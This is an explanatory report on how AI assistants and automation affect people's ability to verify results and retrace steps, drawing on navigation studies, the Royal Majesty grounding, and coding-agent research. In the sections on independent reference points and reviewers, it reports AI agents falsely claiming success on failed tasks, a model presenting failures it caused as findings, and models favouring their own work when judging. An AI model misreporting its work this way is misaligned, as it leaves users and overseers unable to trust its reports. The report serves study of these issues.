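# AI assistants, speed, and the user's ability to check and retrace

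## What is traded and how the loss is measured

Navigation apps, autopilots and AI systems that write software help people reach a result faster than they could alone, but people may lose some ability to tell whether the result is right, or to get back to an earlier point if it is wrong. Researchers have studied this tradeoff in factories and cockpits for more than forty years. Programmers now face it too when they work with coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files and run commands themselves. In this report, "assistant" means any system that does part of a person's task or tells the person what to do next, from a navigation app to a coding agent.

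Brügger, Richter and Fabrikant (2019), in *How does navigation system behavior influence human behavior?*, describe a small case that contains most of the problem. Someone gets off a bus with a friend's address in the phone and no idea where the house is. The phone gives directions and the walker follows them without trouble. But the friend is out, the battery is now dead, and the walker's keys are lying somewhere between the house and the bus stop. Can the walker find the same way back? (The researchers put a version of this to people on real streets in Zurich, and some of them could not do it without mistakes.)

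Verifying means finding out whether a result is right by some means other than the assistant's own output. The walker at the door can verify by reading the name beside the bell. Checking the pin on the phone's map again would not count, because a wrong address in the phone puts the pin on the wrong house too. Backtracking means returning from a wrong result to an earlier point known to be good, such as the bus stop in the walker's case, and continuing from there.

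A person can have one ability without the other. The walker may see at once that this is the wrong door and still not know which way the bus stop lies. A programmer may be able to bring back yesterday's files with one command and have no idea whether yesterday's files were any good. Between them, verifying and backtracking need five things:

1. An independent reference point, meaning information about the right answer whose errors do not follow the assistant's errors. The nameplate is one.
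2. Knowledge of the work at hand: what the person knows about this route, this flight or this program.
3. General skill, such as reading a map or finding a bug, which the person brings along from elsewhere.
4. The habit of looking. Street signs are no help to someone who never glances up from the phone.
5. A state that the person can restore. The walker gets this free, because the bus stop stays where it was. A programmer whose agent has just deleted the only copy of a database does not.

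A person can be short of one of these without being short of the others. For example, a retired taxi driver who has followed a phone's directions through a strange town has plenty of general skill but knows almost nothing about the route.

### Handing over part of the task

Psychologists call what the walker did cognitive offloading, which means using something outside the head to reduce the mental work of a task. The usual definition, from Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert, is broad. *Get the unbalance right* (Florean, Stragà and colleagues, 2026) points out that it includes counting on one's fingers and tilting one's head to read a rotated page.

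Offloading mental work generally helps for as long as the aid is available. Reminders can cut memory errors in laboratory tasks tenfold or more, according to *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*. People also offload more when it takes less time or effort, as *Consequences of cognitive offloading* describes for technical tools. Offloading to a fast assistant takes about as little time and effort as it ever has with any tool.

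Whether offloading a task harms a person's memory or skills is a separate question, and the evidence is mixed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites evidence that people remember offloaded material less well, but also two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. Florean and colleagues add that later studies have not always replicated the memory findings. Offloading a task is therefore not in itself evidence of harm.

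How much the person hands over also matters. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) begins its history with Sheridan and Verplank, who drew up a ten-level scale of automation for operating undersea equipment remotely. Parasuraman and colleagues later separated the level of automation from the type of work the machine takes over, such as deciding or acting. This distinction helps separate the app on the walker's phone, which made every decision about the route but took no action, from a coding agent, which can both decide and act.

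*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the role left to the user.

| User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do if something looks wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps on request and suggests steps; the user plans | Decline the suggestion, since nothing runs without approval |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning and works alongside the user | Edit the plan, or take over the agent's work at any time |
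| Consultant | Plans and carries out the work, asking for preferences | Pause it and ask for changes to earlier steps |
| Approver | Works alone except at obstacles and consequential actions | Approve or refuse when the agent asks |
| Observer | Works alone | Read the log, or switch everything off |

Feng and colleagues treat the level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A developer can make a strong agent ask before every step, or let a weak one run alone on a simple job. The right-hand column matters for backtracking because a user acting as a consultant can still send the agent back to redo an earlier step, whereas an observer can only switch it off, which stops the work without restoring anything.

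### Bainbridge's irony

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process plants and flight decks, explains why the operator of an automated system may be badly placed to step in. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible. The operator is left to watch the machine and to do whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. These remaining tasks are the hard ones, and the operator no longer gets practice for them by doing the easy ones.

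Bainbridge argued that physical skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has only been watching may control a process like a beginner, swinging it above and below the target instead of bringing it there with a few smooth actions. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Operators also usually take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than an ordinary shift does. Telling them to pay attention doesn't solve the problem, because even highly motivated people cannot keep watching for a rare event for more than about half an hour.

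Bainbridge distinguishes skill from "working storage", the operator's running picture of what the plant is doing, or in other words knowledge of the work at hand. This picture takes time to build, and operators of manual plants might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to acquire it. Someone who has to take over an automated plant in a hurry has not had that time. Bainbridge also notes that if the computer uses methods or works at a pace that the operator cannot follow, an operator who disagrees with the outcome cannot trace back through the decisions to see how far they agree.

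This argument rests on examples and gives no figure for how fast or how far a skill declines. Measuring the decline is also difficult because the first people to supervise an automated plant used to run it by hand and still rely on that experience. Testing them may give reassuring results even if testing their successors would not.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the irony to today's AI agents, citing among other things developers who feel remote from code that they must review. They call the evidence emerging, and some of it is self-reported. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, use a model to show that the irony can arise even when nobody is careless. In the model, an organisation decides how much practice to pay for. When its automated checker improves, extra human skill prevents fewer errors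 while the checker is running, so the organisation buys less practice. In their numerical example, which is not based on workplace data, an organisation with the best checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker runs and 21.5% when it first fails. With the weakest checker, the figures are 86.8% and 75.0%. The damage is temporary in the model, since retraining starts at once and reduces the gap to 6 points within ten periods. The result also depends on human skill and the checker being substitutes, and Gan and Gan grant that some tools make expertise more valuable.

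### Two measures

The 99.3% organisation would do better in a test with the checker running, but that result would not show how well it would do if the checker failed. More generally, Gan and Gan point out that one measurement with the tool present cannot show whether its users are learning or losing anything. At some stage, somebody has to measure unaided performance, meaning how well people do without the assistant.

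Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, defines two quantities for this purpose. Trattner's subject is the checking of factual claims, but the arithmetic works for any task with a score. In simplified notation, with A and B standing for two kinds of practice:

Tool-removal cost of A = W(A) − U(A)

Transfer effect of A against B = L(A) − L(B)

W(A) is the average score, soon after practice A, of people who have the assistant during the test. U(A) is the average score of people with the same practice history who take the test without it. L(A) and L(B) are average scores on new tasks at a later date, after practices A and B, with no one using an assistant. Tool-removal cost therefore compares people with the same practice history who do or don't have the assistant, while the transfer effect compares people with different practice histories on the same later test.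 In both cases, people should be assigned to conditions at random. Trattner's full equations also specify the population, the pool of test items, the delay and the other resources available, such as web search. Two studies that differ on any of these can get different results and both be correct.

In this example with invented numbers, new employees learn to judge whether short computer programs work correctly. One group practises with an assistant and takes a test immediately afterwards. A coin toss decides who keeps the assistant for the test. Those who keep it get 90% right, and those who lose it get 60%. Another group practises on the same number of programs without an assistant. A week later, everyone takes a new test unaided. Those who practised with the assistant get 60%, and those who practised without it get 74%.

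The tool-removal cost is 90 − 60 = 30 points. That number alone doesn't prove harm, because it would be the same if the assistant were good at the job and these employees had scored 60% without it since the day they arrived. If the developer improves the assistant so that people using it reach 96%, the "cost" rises to 36 points even though the employees haven't changed. Trattner concedes that despite its name, which is kept for continuity, the quantity measures what the tool adds at that moment, not dependence or lost skill.

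The transfer effect is 60 − 74 = −14 points. This is better evidence that the assistant hindered learning, but the result depends on the comparison group. Suppose another group spent the practice period on something unrelated and scored 52% a week later (again an invented figure). The assisted group scored 8 points higher than this group. Practice with the assistant therefore taught people something, but less than practice without it would have.

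Speed also makes it harder to choose a comparison. The two practice groups worked through the same number of programs, and the assisted group presumably finished sooner. If both had practised for the same time, the assisted group would have seen more programs, and the gap might have narrowed. A school with a fixed timetable should probably compare groups over equal hours, but an employer who wants the saved time for other work should compare them over equal numbers of tasks.

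It is hard to hold the history fixed in real studies. Trattner reports a study of 552 American adults in which people who had practised judging health claims with an AI system judged four more claims with it and then four without it. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 69.2% in one version of the interface and from 92.1% to 64.3% in the other. These drops of about 19 and 28 points may be partly due to tiredness or practice, because the unaided claims always came last, and Trattner declines to count either as a proper measurement of the effect of removing the tool.

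### Why the timing of the tests matters

Neither measure shows whether anyone got worse, because that requires testing people before they start using the assistant. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, defines the absolute change as K₁ − K₀, where K₀ is unaided capability at the outset and K₁ is unaided capability after a period of use. For the invented employees, the transfer effect of −14 is compatible with different absolute changes. If both practice groups could judge 50% of programs correctly at the outset, the assisted group gained 10 points and the other group gained 24, so the shortfall of 14 is skill never gained. If both started at 70%, the assisted group lost 10 points, which is deskilling in the strict sense, and the other group gained 4.

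The before and after tests also have to be equally hard and use different questions. A study of absolute loss needs a comparison group as well, because changes over time other than the use of the assistant could cause a drop in scores.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports the earlier test, in which participants solved logic puzzles unaided, then with AI help available on request, then unaided again. In the last round, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. The help-seekers' speed in the middle round overstated their later unaided speed by 0.22 items a minute. Because participants chose whether to ask for help, part of the difference between the groups may come from differences in the kind of people who ask.

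The interval before the final test matters just as much, as Florean and colleagues illustrate in an online experiment with undergraduates. Participants planned the shortest route between points on a map while obeying rules about the order of visits. Some practised on maps where colours marked the places to visit and arrows showed the ordering rules. They took about 146 seconds a map with these aids and about 267 once the aids were removed, while people who had practised without aids took 218 on the test maps. As in the invented example, the immediate gap was large and the shortfall against unaided practice was smaller.

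Florean and colleagues offer a likelier explanation for the 267 seconds than lost skill. The aids let people see a rough route at a glance, and once the aids were gone, people had trouble giving up that method and planning piece by piece from memory. The groups without aids had needed only 204 to 236 seconds on their very first maps, so lost skill would mean that a few assisted maps, in a session of around fifty minutes, left people worse at route planning than when they started. An earlier experiment, in which the aid was a pen for marking the map, fits the researchers' explanation. Losing the pen slowed people down more than gaining it sped others up, except among those with strong spatial working memory. A test in the same session can't show whether the trouble would pass after ten more maps.

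An early test can also miss a real difference. Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, had 120 students read short passages and then either reread them or write down what they could remember. After five minutes the rereaders recalled more than the students who had tested themselves (81% against 75%), but after a week they recalled less (42% against 56%). In a second experiment the reversal was larger, and the students who had only reread were the most confident that they would remember the passage. Neither experiment involved an AI assistant, but rereading resembles assisted practice in that it is easier than the alternative and gives better results at first.

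Trattner suggests waiting 7 to 14 days before the unaided test, but adds that even this delay does not establish effects that last for months. Few studies test people much later than that. Among the trials of AI assistance that Fan reviews, one retested participants after a week and another gave a surprise test after 45 days.

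## What makes a reference point independent

The nameplate beside the bell is a good check on the walker's phone because nobody copied it from the phone. A second source helps catch a mistake only to the extent that it is right when the first is wrong. Two sources can each be right 99% of the time and still be useless as checks on each other if they make the same mistakes at the same times.

A second display of the same data, such as the pin on the walker's map, fails this test. The assistant's explanation often fails it too, because whatever caused the mistake can also shape the explanation. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an example from tests of AI models on the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research group. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget (roughly, how much text they could produce) too low, so 22%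 of the runs could not return an answer. It then treated these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

An agent's report that it has finished is even less useful. Zapier, a software vendor, tests agents on office tasks that span several apps. In the analysis of failed tasks in its *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, Claude Opus had wrongly reported success in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 (since superseded) in 84% and Gemini in 91%. The user learns almost nothing from a report of success if the agent makes one almost regardless of what happened.

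Asking the model the same question again catches slips that vary from one attempt to the next, but not a misconception that affects every attempt.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

In June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground off Massachusetts with a working independent source on its bridge. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the accident and published the details in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

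The ship left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June. Half an hour later, the navigator compared the positions from the GPS receiver, which uses satellites, and the Loran-C receiver, which uses radio stations on land. They agreed to within about a mile. About twenty minutes later, the GPS antenna cable began to separate at its connector. Without satellite signals, the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, as the cruise line had configured it to do. It estimated the ship's position from its last known position and its heading and speed, without correcting for the wind and current pushing the ship sideways.

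The receiver chirped for one second and showed SOL and DR on a small screen in the chart room, behind the main console. It also marked the data it sent to the autopilot as invalid. But the autopilot's designers had not programmed it to read that mark, because they expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send blanks. The autopilot therefore steered by the estimates, and the map on the console kept showing the ship on its planned track. Over the next day and a half, wind and sea from the east-northeast carried the ship off that track.

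The autopilot had its own check, a separate dead-reckoning calculation, and sounded a loud alarm if the result differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres. While the receiver was using satellites, the two positions came from independent sources. Once the receiver was dead reckoning too, both calculations used the same compass and speed log and gave essentially the same wrong position, so the alarm could not sound. Earlier GPS interruptions had usually set it off, and the investigators thought the officers probably took its silence to mean that the GPS was working.

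On the second evening the chief officer saw a radar echo about where and when he expected the first buoy of the Boston traffic lanes. It probably came from a different buoy, about 15 miles from the one he expected, but glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing it. He told the ship's master that they had passed the right one. After dark the lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights that ships in the traffic lanes don't normally see. The second officer, now on watch, acknowledged the reports and did nothing. He never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had missed the buoy. A lookout then reported blue and white water dead ahead. At 10:25 pm the ship struck a shoal about 17 miles from where the officers thought they were. None of the 1,509 people on board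 was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

| Check on the ship's position | Where its information came from | Could it reveal this error? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map on the console | GPS receiver | No | Showed the ship on track |
| Hourly positions on the paper chart | GPS receiver, copied by hand | No | Matched the map |
| Position alarm | Two estimates from one compass and one speed log | No | Stayed silent |
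| Loran-C receiver | Radio stations on land | Yes | Officers made no deliberate comparison |
| Depth alarm | Echoes from the seabed | Yes | Remained at its harbour setting of zero |
| Buoys, lights and water | Lookouts, officers and radar | Yes | Officers misread them or did not act |

The first three rows are mostly failures of design, and the last three mostly failures of the crew. The NTSB divided them similarly in its letters to the two companies. Its *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the autopilot's manufacturer points out that the autopilot took its position from one receiver at a time and could not compare two, and that the console did not visibly change when the GPS did. If the autopilot had compared GPS with Loran-C and sounded an alarm when they differed, the accident might not have happened. The *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the cruise line concentrates on the officers and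 their training. A longer radar range would have shown the second officer Nantucket Island, and a chart would have shown him that the nearest flashing red light marked the shoal. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers at 5 and 6 pm and found them about a mile apart. His testimony is hard to reconcile with the Loran-C receiver, which showed the correct position at the grounding and no sign of having malfunctioned. The investigators concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking.

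The radar echo is less clear-cut than it appears in the table. The echo did not depend on the GPS, but the chief officer used the ship's GPS position to decide which buoy it came from. The master sensibly asked his officers about the buoys, but the officers who answered were reading the GPS. An observation or a colleague can start out independent and stop being so once the assistant's output determines how the evidence is interpreted.

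### How much a second source catches

Suppose two sources are each wrong with probability p, and r is the correlation between their errors. If r is 0, a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely, and if r is 1, whenever one is wrong, the other is too.

Probability that both are wrong = p² + r·p(1 − p)

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared causes. If p is 5%, both sources are wrong 0.25% of the time when r = 0 and about 2.6% of the time when r = 0.5, more than ten times as often.

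Rearranging the formula shows that the second source is right on a share (1 − p)(1 − r) of the first source's mistakes. If p is 5%, the first source makes 500 mistakes in 10,000 answers. The second is right on 475 of them when r = 0, on about 237 when r = 0.5, and on none when r = 1. More accurate sources raise this share only slightly. If p falls from 5% to 1% while r stays at 0.5, the share rises from 47.5% to 49.5%.

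Two wrong sources can still expose an error if they disagree. At r = 0.5, both sources are wrong on about 263 of the 10,000 answers. If they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, about 158 of these mistakes stay hidden and the other 105 show up as disagreements. This only works when a question has more than one possible wrong answer. A ship's position can be wrong in countless ways, but "is this code correct?" has only one wrong answer, so two mistaken reviewers always agree. A disagreement also doesn't show which source to believe. With p at 5% for both, when only one source is wrong, it is equally likely to be either, so someone has to find out which one.

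### How often AI models make the same mistakes

A second company's model may not give an independent opinion, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the smaller leaderboard, where random choice would give 33%, and 42% of the time on the larger one, where random choice would give about 13%.

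Using models from different companies reduced shared errors only a little. With other characteristics held constant, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 2.2 percentage points more often on one leaderboard and 6.6 points more often on the other. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Mistakes in the tests' answer keys may explain some of this, since accurate models will agree with each other wherever the key is wrong.

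Some agreement also comes from questions with one especially tempting wrong option, which any two models might pick. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) adjusts for this. Each model answers every question five times, and a pair's expected rate of shared wrong answers accounts for how often the other models' wrong answers coincide on the same question. The adjustment matters more to someone studying why models resemble each other than to a user, who will miss the mistake whatever caused it.

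The overlap was larger on questions about Colombian law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best model's 90.5%. The vote included weaker models, which explains part of the shortfall, but weaker models can still produce an accurate vote if their errors are independent. If 15 such models were each right 75% of the time, the majority would be right about 98% of the time.

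*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between them. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough.

None of these numbers is a suitable value for r in the formula. The forecasting figures measure how far probabilities missed, whereas r concerns answers that are either right or wrong. The 60% and 87% figures cover only cases where both models erred, and don't measure how often that happens. The numbers do show that a second model is much less independent than one might expect from its different name and maker.

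### Tests, reviewers, citations and memory

Programmers often check code by running tests, and a coding agent will write those too. A test runs the code on some input and compares the output with an expected answer, so whether the test is an independent check depends on where that answer came from. Suppose a user asks for free delivery on orders over $50. The agent reads this as $50 or more, writes the code that way, and adds a test that expects free delivery at exactly $50. The test passes despite the error because its expected answer came from the same misreading as the code.

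Experiments show a related problem when models write tests from code that already contains a bug. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), only 2.98% of such tests exposed the bug by failing on the buggy version and passing on the corrected one. Models also wrote more tests that expected the faulty behaviour than they did when they started from corrected code. Programmers often judge a set of tests by its coverage, meaning how much of the code the tests run, but a test can run every line and still expect the wrong result. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found that coverage was only weakly related to catching bugs when the tests came from buggy code.

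Outside information can help a model write much better tests. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) gave a model the description of each bug and the change that had fixed it, and its tests caught 20 of 29 bugs. Tests that people had written earlier, without knowing about the bugs, caught 5. This result compares what the test writers knew more than who they were, and it applies only after somebody has found the bug. A description of what the program should do helps less. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), models that had such a description, and even inputs known to trigger the faults, still wrote tests that caught at most about 30% of them. So a user who supplies a few expected answers worked out by hand probably adds more independence than one who asks the agent for fifty more tests.

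A second language model reviewing the work shares the errors already described, which bias its verdicts in predictable ways. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade others, it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. Each grading model therefore overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

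Models may also favour their own work, but high self-ratings alone don't establish this, because the model may have written better answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) accounts for this by comparing a model's ratings of its own answers with "gold" judgments that stand in for their real quality. In *UDA* (2025), some models underrated themselves, with bias on one set of questions ranging from −38% to +90% relative to other judges.

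*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), a later round of the Epoch AI tests, found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and that models preferred their own output to better human work. A model with this bias is a poor choice to decide between its own draft and a colleague's correction. Proposals to replace human code review with reviewing agents depend heavily on how far such errors overlap. Proof checkers avoid this particular problem because they test each logical step by fixed rules.

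A citation that the assistant supplies can be a good reference point, but only if the user opens it. Somebody else wrote the document, so checking it will reveal an invented source or a misreported finding, while reading the assistant's summary will not. But if the assistant took its claim from that document and the document is wrong, the two will agree. The assistant also chose which document to cite, so the user has to search separately to find out whether others contradict it.

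The user's own memory is the easiest of these to mistake for an independent source, because it feels like knowledge. Suppose an assistant tells a programmer on Monday that a function never returns an empty list, and on Friday it writes code that relies on this. The code looks right to the programmer, who remembers that the list is never empty. The hourly positions on the Royal Majesty's chart had the same weakness. Officers plotted them by hand but took them from the GPS, and the NTSB concluded that the plotting "in no way verified the validity of the GPS data". The programmer's memory can show that the assistant has changed its answer since Monday, but not that Monday's answer was right, unless the programmer also read the function or ran it.

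## Knowing the work at hand: a route just walked, code just accepted

A person without a second source may still catch a mistake if they know the work. Someone who lives in a neighbourhood notices when a taxi driver's phone shows the wrong street, and someone who wrote a program last week may notice that one of its lines has changed. This knowledge is separate from general skill, and even a seven-year-old has it for the route they walk to school every day.

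Programmers can also write code that performs well without understanding it, or understand code that performs badly. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) describes ten experienced developers who worked with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. One developer's code passed 112 of 136 tests, but the developer could not explain how it worked. Another's passed only 31, but the developer explained it well. Performance and understanding matched for the other eight. Still, a program that passes its tests does not prove that the developer understands it.

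### What a walker can know about a route

Researchers commonly divide knowledge of a place into three kinds, which *Navigating by Design* (Liu, Zhang and Sun, 2025) defines. Landmark knowledge means recognising particular things along the way, such as a bakery. Route knowledge means knowing the order of actions, such as turning left at the bakery and then going straight on at the church. Survey knowledge means knowing where places lie relative to one another, as on a map.

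A walker with only landmark knowledge can recognize the right street but can't tell which way to turn. Route knowledge is enough to repeat the walk, but if roadworks block the way, the walker needs survey knowledge to work out a detour. In practice the three kinds overlap, and researchers disagree about whether people acquire them in that order.

People who follow directions have less reason to learn about their surroundings. In earlier studies that Brügger and colleagues review, people with navigation apps arrived sooner than people with paper maps but learned less about their surroundings. One explanation is that the app makes the decisions, so the walker doesn't need to look for the information needed to make them. Another is that the screen takes up attention. Its moving dot draws the eye, and the walker has to keep switching between the map's view from above and the street ahead.

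Liu and colleagues tested the effect of the screen in a driving simulator. The system always chose the route, and only the way it gave instructions varied. Seventy-five students drove a virtual route of about 8 km twice, with instructions on a display, in speech or in both, and knew that they should memorise the route. Then they drove it again from memory, in the same direction. Students who had only heard the instructions got an average of 4.3 of the nine turns right, and students who had only seen them got 3.3.

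That fits the idea that a display distracts people from the road. But students who had both the display and the speech got 4.2 turns right, so adding a display to the speech did little harm on this test. It did more harm on another test, in which students judged which of two scenes came first and the group with both did worst. Spoken directions may simply be easier to remember than arrows. Even the best group missed more than half of the turns after two guided drives.

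Students who rated their sense of direction highly also got more turns right, 4.3 compared with 3.6 for those who rated it poorly, but the researchers found no sign that this skill protected them from the display's drawbacks. Whether years of following a phone weaken the skill is a separate question.

### The way back in Zurich

Brügger and colleagues studied the problem outdoors, using the lost keys and the dead battery as their scenario. They recruited 64 people, mostly first-year students, who did not know the neighbourhood. Each participant carried a tablet showing an 800-metre route with 14 intersections and six turns, and had to walk it as quickly as possible without running. They knew that a second task would follow, but not what it was.

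The researchers varied who chose the landmarks and when the app showed the walker's position. For half of the participants, the app picked three landmarks: a residential home, a pair of flagpoles and a bus stop. It put a description of each one on the map and vibrated for five seconds as the walker approached. The other half had to pick three places that mattered for the route and type a few keywords about each. The walker's position appeared either all the time as a blue dot or for ten seconds after the walker pressed a button. Combining the two features gave four groups of 16.

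The walk out averaged a little over nine minutes. Nobody made a wrong turn, and the groups' times did not differ detectably, even though the people who had to type stopped two or three times to do it. Then the researchers took the app away and asked everyone to return by the same route. An experimenter followed about ten metres behind and called people back whenever they chose the wrong street.

| Who picked the landmarks | How the walker's position appeared | Made at least one wrong turn on the way back | Made none |
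|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | All the time | 3 of 16 | 13 of 16 (81%) |
| Walker | On request | 3 of 16 | 13 of 16 (81%) |
| App | All the time | 6 of 16 | 10 of 16 (63%) |
| App | On request | 10 of 16 | 6 of 16 (38%) |

General skill probably doesn't explain the gap, because the groups rated their own spatial abilities about equally and scored about equally on a test of remembering where buildings stood on a map. The groups differed in what they had done on the way out. People who picked their own landmarks had to look at the street and decide what was worth remembering while they stood in it. The others looked down when they felt a vibration, which the app had timed.

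In that comparison, picking landmarks may have helped people, the notices may have hurt them, or both. The design doesn't show which, because every version of the app either gave the walker a landmark task or interrupted the walk with a notice. No version just showed the route, as an ordinary navigation app does, and nobody made the outbound walk without an app. People who picked their own landmarks also had a hint that the others lacked, since the instructions asked them for places relevant to the route.

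The researchers had expected the worst results from people whose app did everything. People who had to ask for their position did even worse (last row of the table), but only when the app picked the landmarks. They pressed the button a median of 14 times during a walk of about nine minutes, compared with 3 times for those who picked their own landmarks. With nothing else to do, the heavy users may have kept checking the dot, which took their eyes off the street, even though the button should have made them more self-reliant. They may also have pressed it because they were already unsure where they were, in which case knowing the route badly led to the presses rather than resulting from them.

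Brügger and colleagues also suggest that this group zoomed, panned and rotated the map too much. This is less convincing, because the people who had the button and picked their own landmarks handled the map about as much and did well.

The anomaly may be due to chance. If the two versions were equally good, groups of 16 would still show a gap at least as large as six people against ten nearly 30% of the time (by Fisher's exact test). The difference in the number of errors across all four groups is harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.034), but errors were few. Of the 64 people, 42 made none and only four made as many as three.

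The attention explanation is also an inference. Everyone wore eye-tracking glasses, but only 26 recordings were good enough to use. The analysis measured how long people's gaze rested in one place, not what they were looking at, and that time did not seem to differ between the versions of the app.

People's sense of how well they knew the route was a poor guide to how well they could retrace it. They rated the return as fairly easy before setting off and even easier afterwards, although about a third of them had just taken at least one wrong turn. The ratings did not differ detectably between the groups. Outside the experiment, walkers would also have to notice their wrong turns, but here the experimenter did that for them. The experiment therefore measures whether people could backtrack, but provides little evidence about whether they could have detected their own errors.

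### Why going back can need different knowledge

Suppose a walker turns left at the bakery, goes straight on at the church and turns right at the school. To get back, the walker turns left at the school, goes straight on at the church and turns right at the bakery. The walker has to reverse the order, swap left and right, and recognise each building from the other side.

*A novel virtual-reality-based route-learning test suite* argues that people who retrace a route do more than mirror the turns they remember. On this view, they also need to know how places lie relative to one another, which is closer to survey knowledge. In *Componential cognitive correlates of wayfinding in 5- to 6-year-old children*, retracing was the most difficult of the wayfinding tasks for the children.

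If the two directions draw on different knowledge, practising one might not help with the other, and could even hinder it. Liu and Yang (2025) found both results in *Practice Testing Facilitates Forward Navigation but Undermines Backward Navigation During Map Learning*. Students studied routes on simple street maps, each with 16 crossings, and then spent another minute on each map. On some maps they looked at the route again, and on others they practised it from memory by moving a cursor from crossing to crossing, with a tick or a cross after each choice. They took the final test a day later.

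In the first experiment, 60 students were tested in the same direction they had practised. They got about 1.7 more crossings right on the routes they had practised than on the routes they had looked at again. In the second experiment, another 60 students had to go from the end to the start, and they got about 0.9 fewer crossings right on the practised routes. Practice improved their memory for the places beside the route in both experiments, but in the second this was unrelated to how well they found the way back. On the way back, a student has to turn "left at the KFC" into "right at the KFC", and remembering the KFC doesn't help with that.

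Liu and Yang suspected that students lost the route's overall shape because they moved the cursor one crossing at a time. In a third experiment, the screen drew the path behind the cursor. Forward practice then did not detectably harm the return, but it did not help either. Students who practised the route backwards got about one more crossing right than those who looked at it again. The drawn path is a plausible remedy, but the third experiment had no group that practised without it, so the evidence comes from comparing two experiments with different students and study times.

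A navigation app that gives one instruction at a time also breaks the route into pieces, and might cause the same difficulty. This is only an analogy, since these students used flat maps with straight roads, without guidance. In Zurich, by contrast, people who had marked landmarks did well on the way back. They had stood in the street and looked around, which may have taught them more about the layout than clicking through crossings on a screen would.

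### Code written by an agent

A programmer who accepts an agent's edits is in a similar position to the walker who follows the dot. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such programmers know the resulting code. The researchers gave 54 computer science students at two US colleges up to 50 minutes to build a small web game called zic-zac-zoe. It is a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board, in which players place two symbols per turn and win by filling a row or a column. The researchers did not tell the students that questions about the code would follow.

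Half of the students had a coding agent that edited their files directly. It showed them each change to accept or reject, and summarised what it had done. The other half had a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only short explanations or generic snippets of up to five lines. These students had to write the program themselves or adapt the snippets by hand.

Students who used the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements. All the students then answered 12 questions about their own code, which they couldn't see apart from any snippets in the questions. A language model had written the questions from each student's files, using fixed patterns, and the researchers checked samples for errors.

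| Question about the student's own code | Agent users correct | Chatbot users correct |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names does your code contain? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this snippet for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this snippet changed? | 74% | 75% |

Averaged over the four question types, agent users got about 67% right and chatbot users about 84%. The largest gap was in recognising one's own code, where agent users did only a little better than the 50% expected from guessing between two snippets. But that question mostly tests memory, and a programmer can know what a program does without remembering which of two equivalent versions it uses. The gap on the purpose of a snippet is more worrying, because students had the snippet in front of them and still often didn't know what it was for.

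In the last row, however, the groups did equally well at predicting what a change would do, which is close to what a programmer needs when checking an edit. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the website behaved even if they did not know the code. Either way, the results don't show that agent users understood nothing about their programs.

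Agent users also had more to remember. Their main program files averaged 125 lines, compared with 83 for chatbot users, probably because they had met more of the requirements. But how much of the game a student had finished hardly predicted their comprehension score, so it is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Next, the students had 20 minutes to add another way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button to their own programs. This time everyone had only the chatbot. Students who had used the agent earlier met about 4 percentage points more of the new requirements, but the 95% confidence interval, from 16 points worse to 24 points better, is too wide to tell which group did better.

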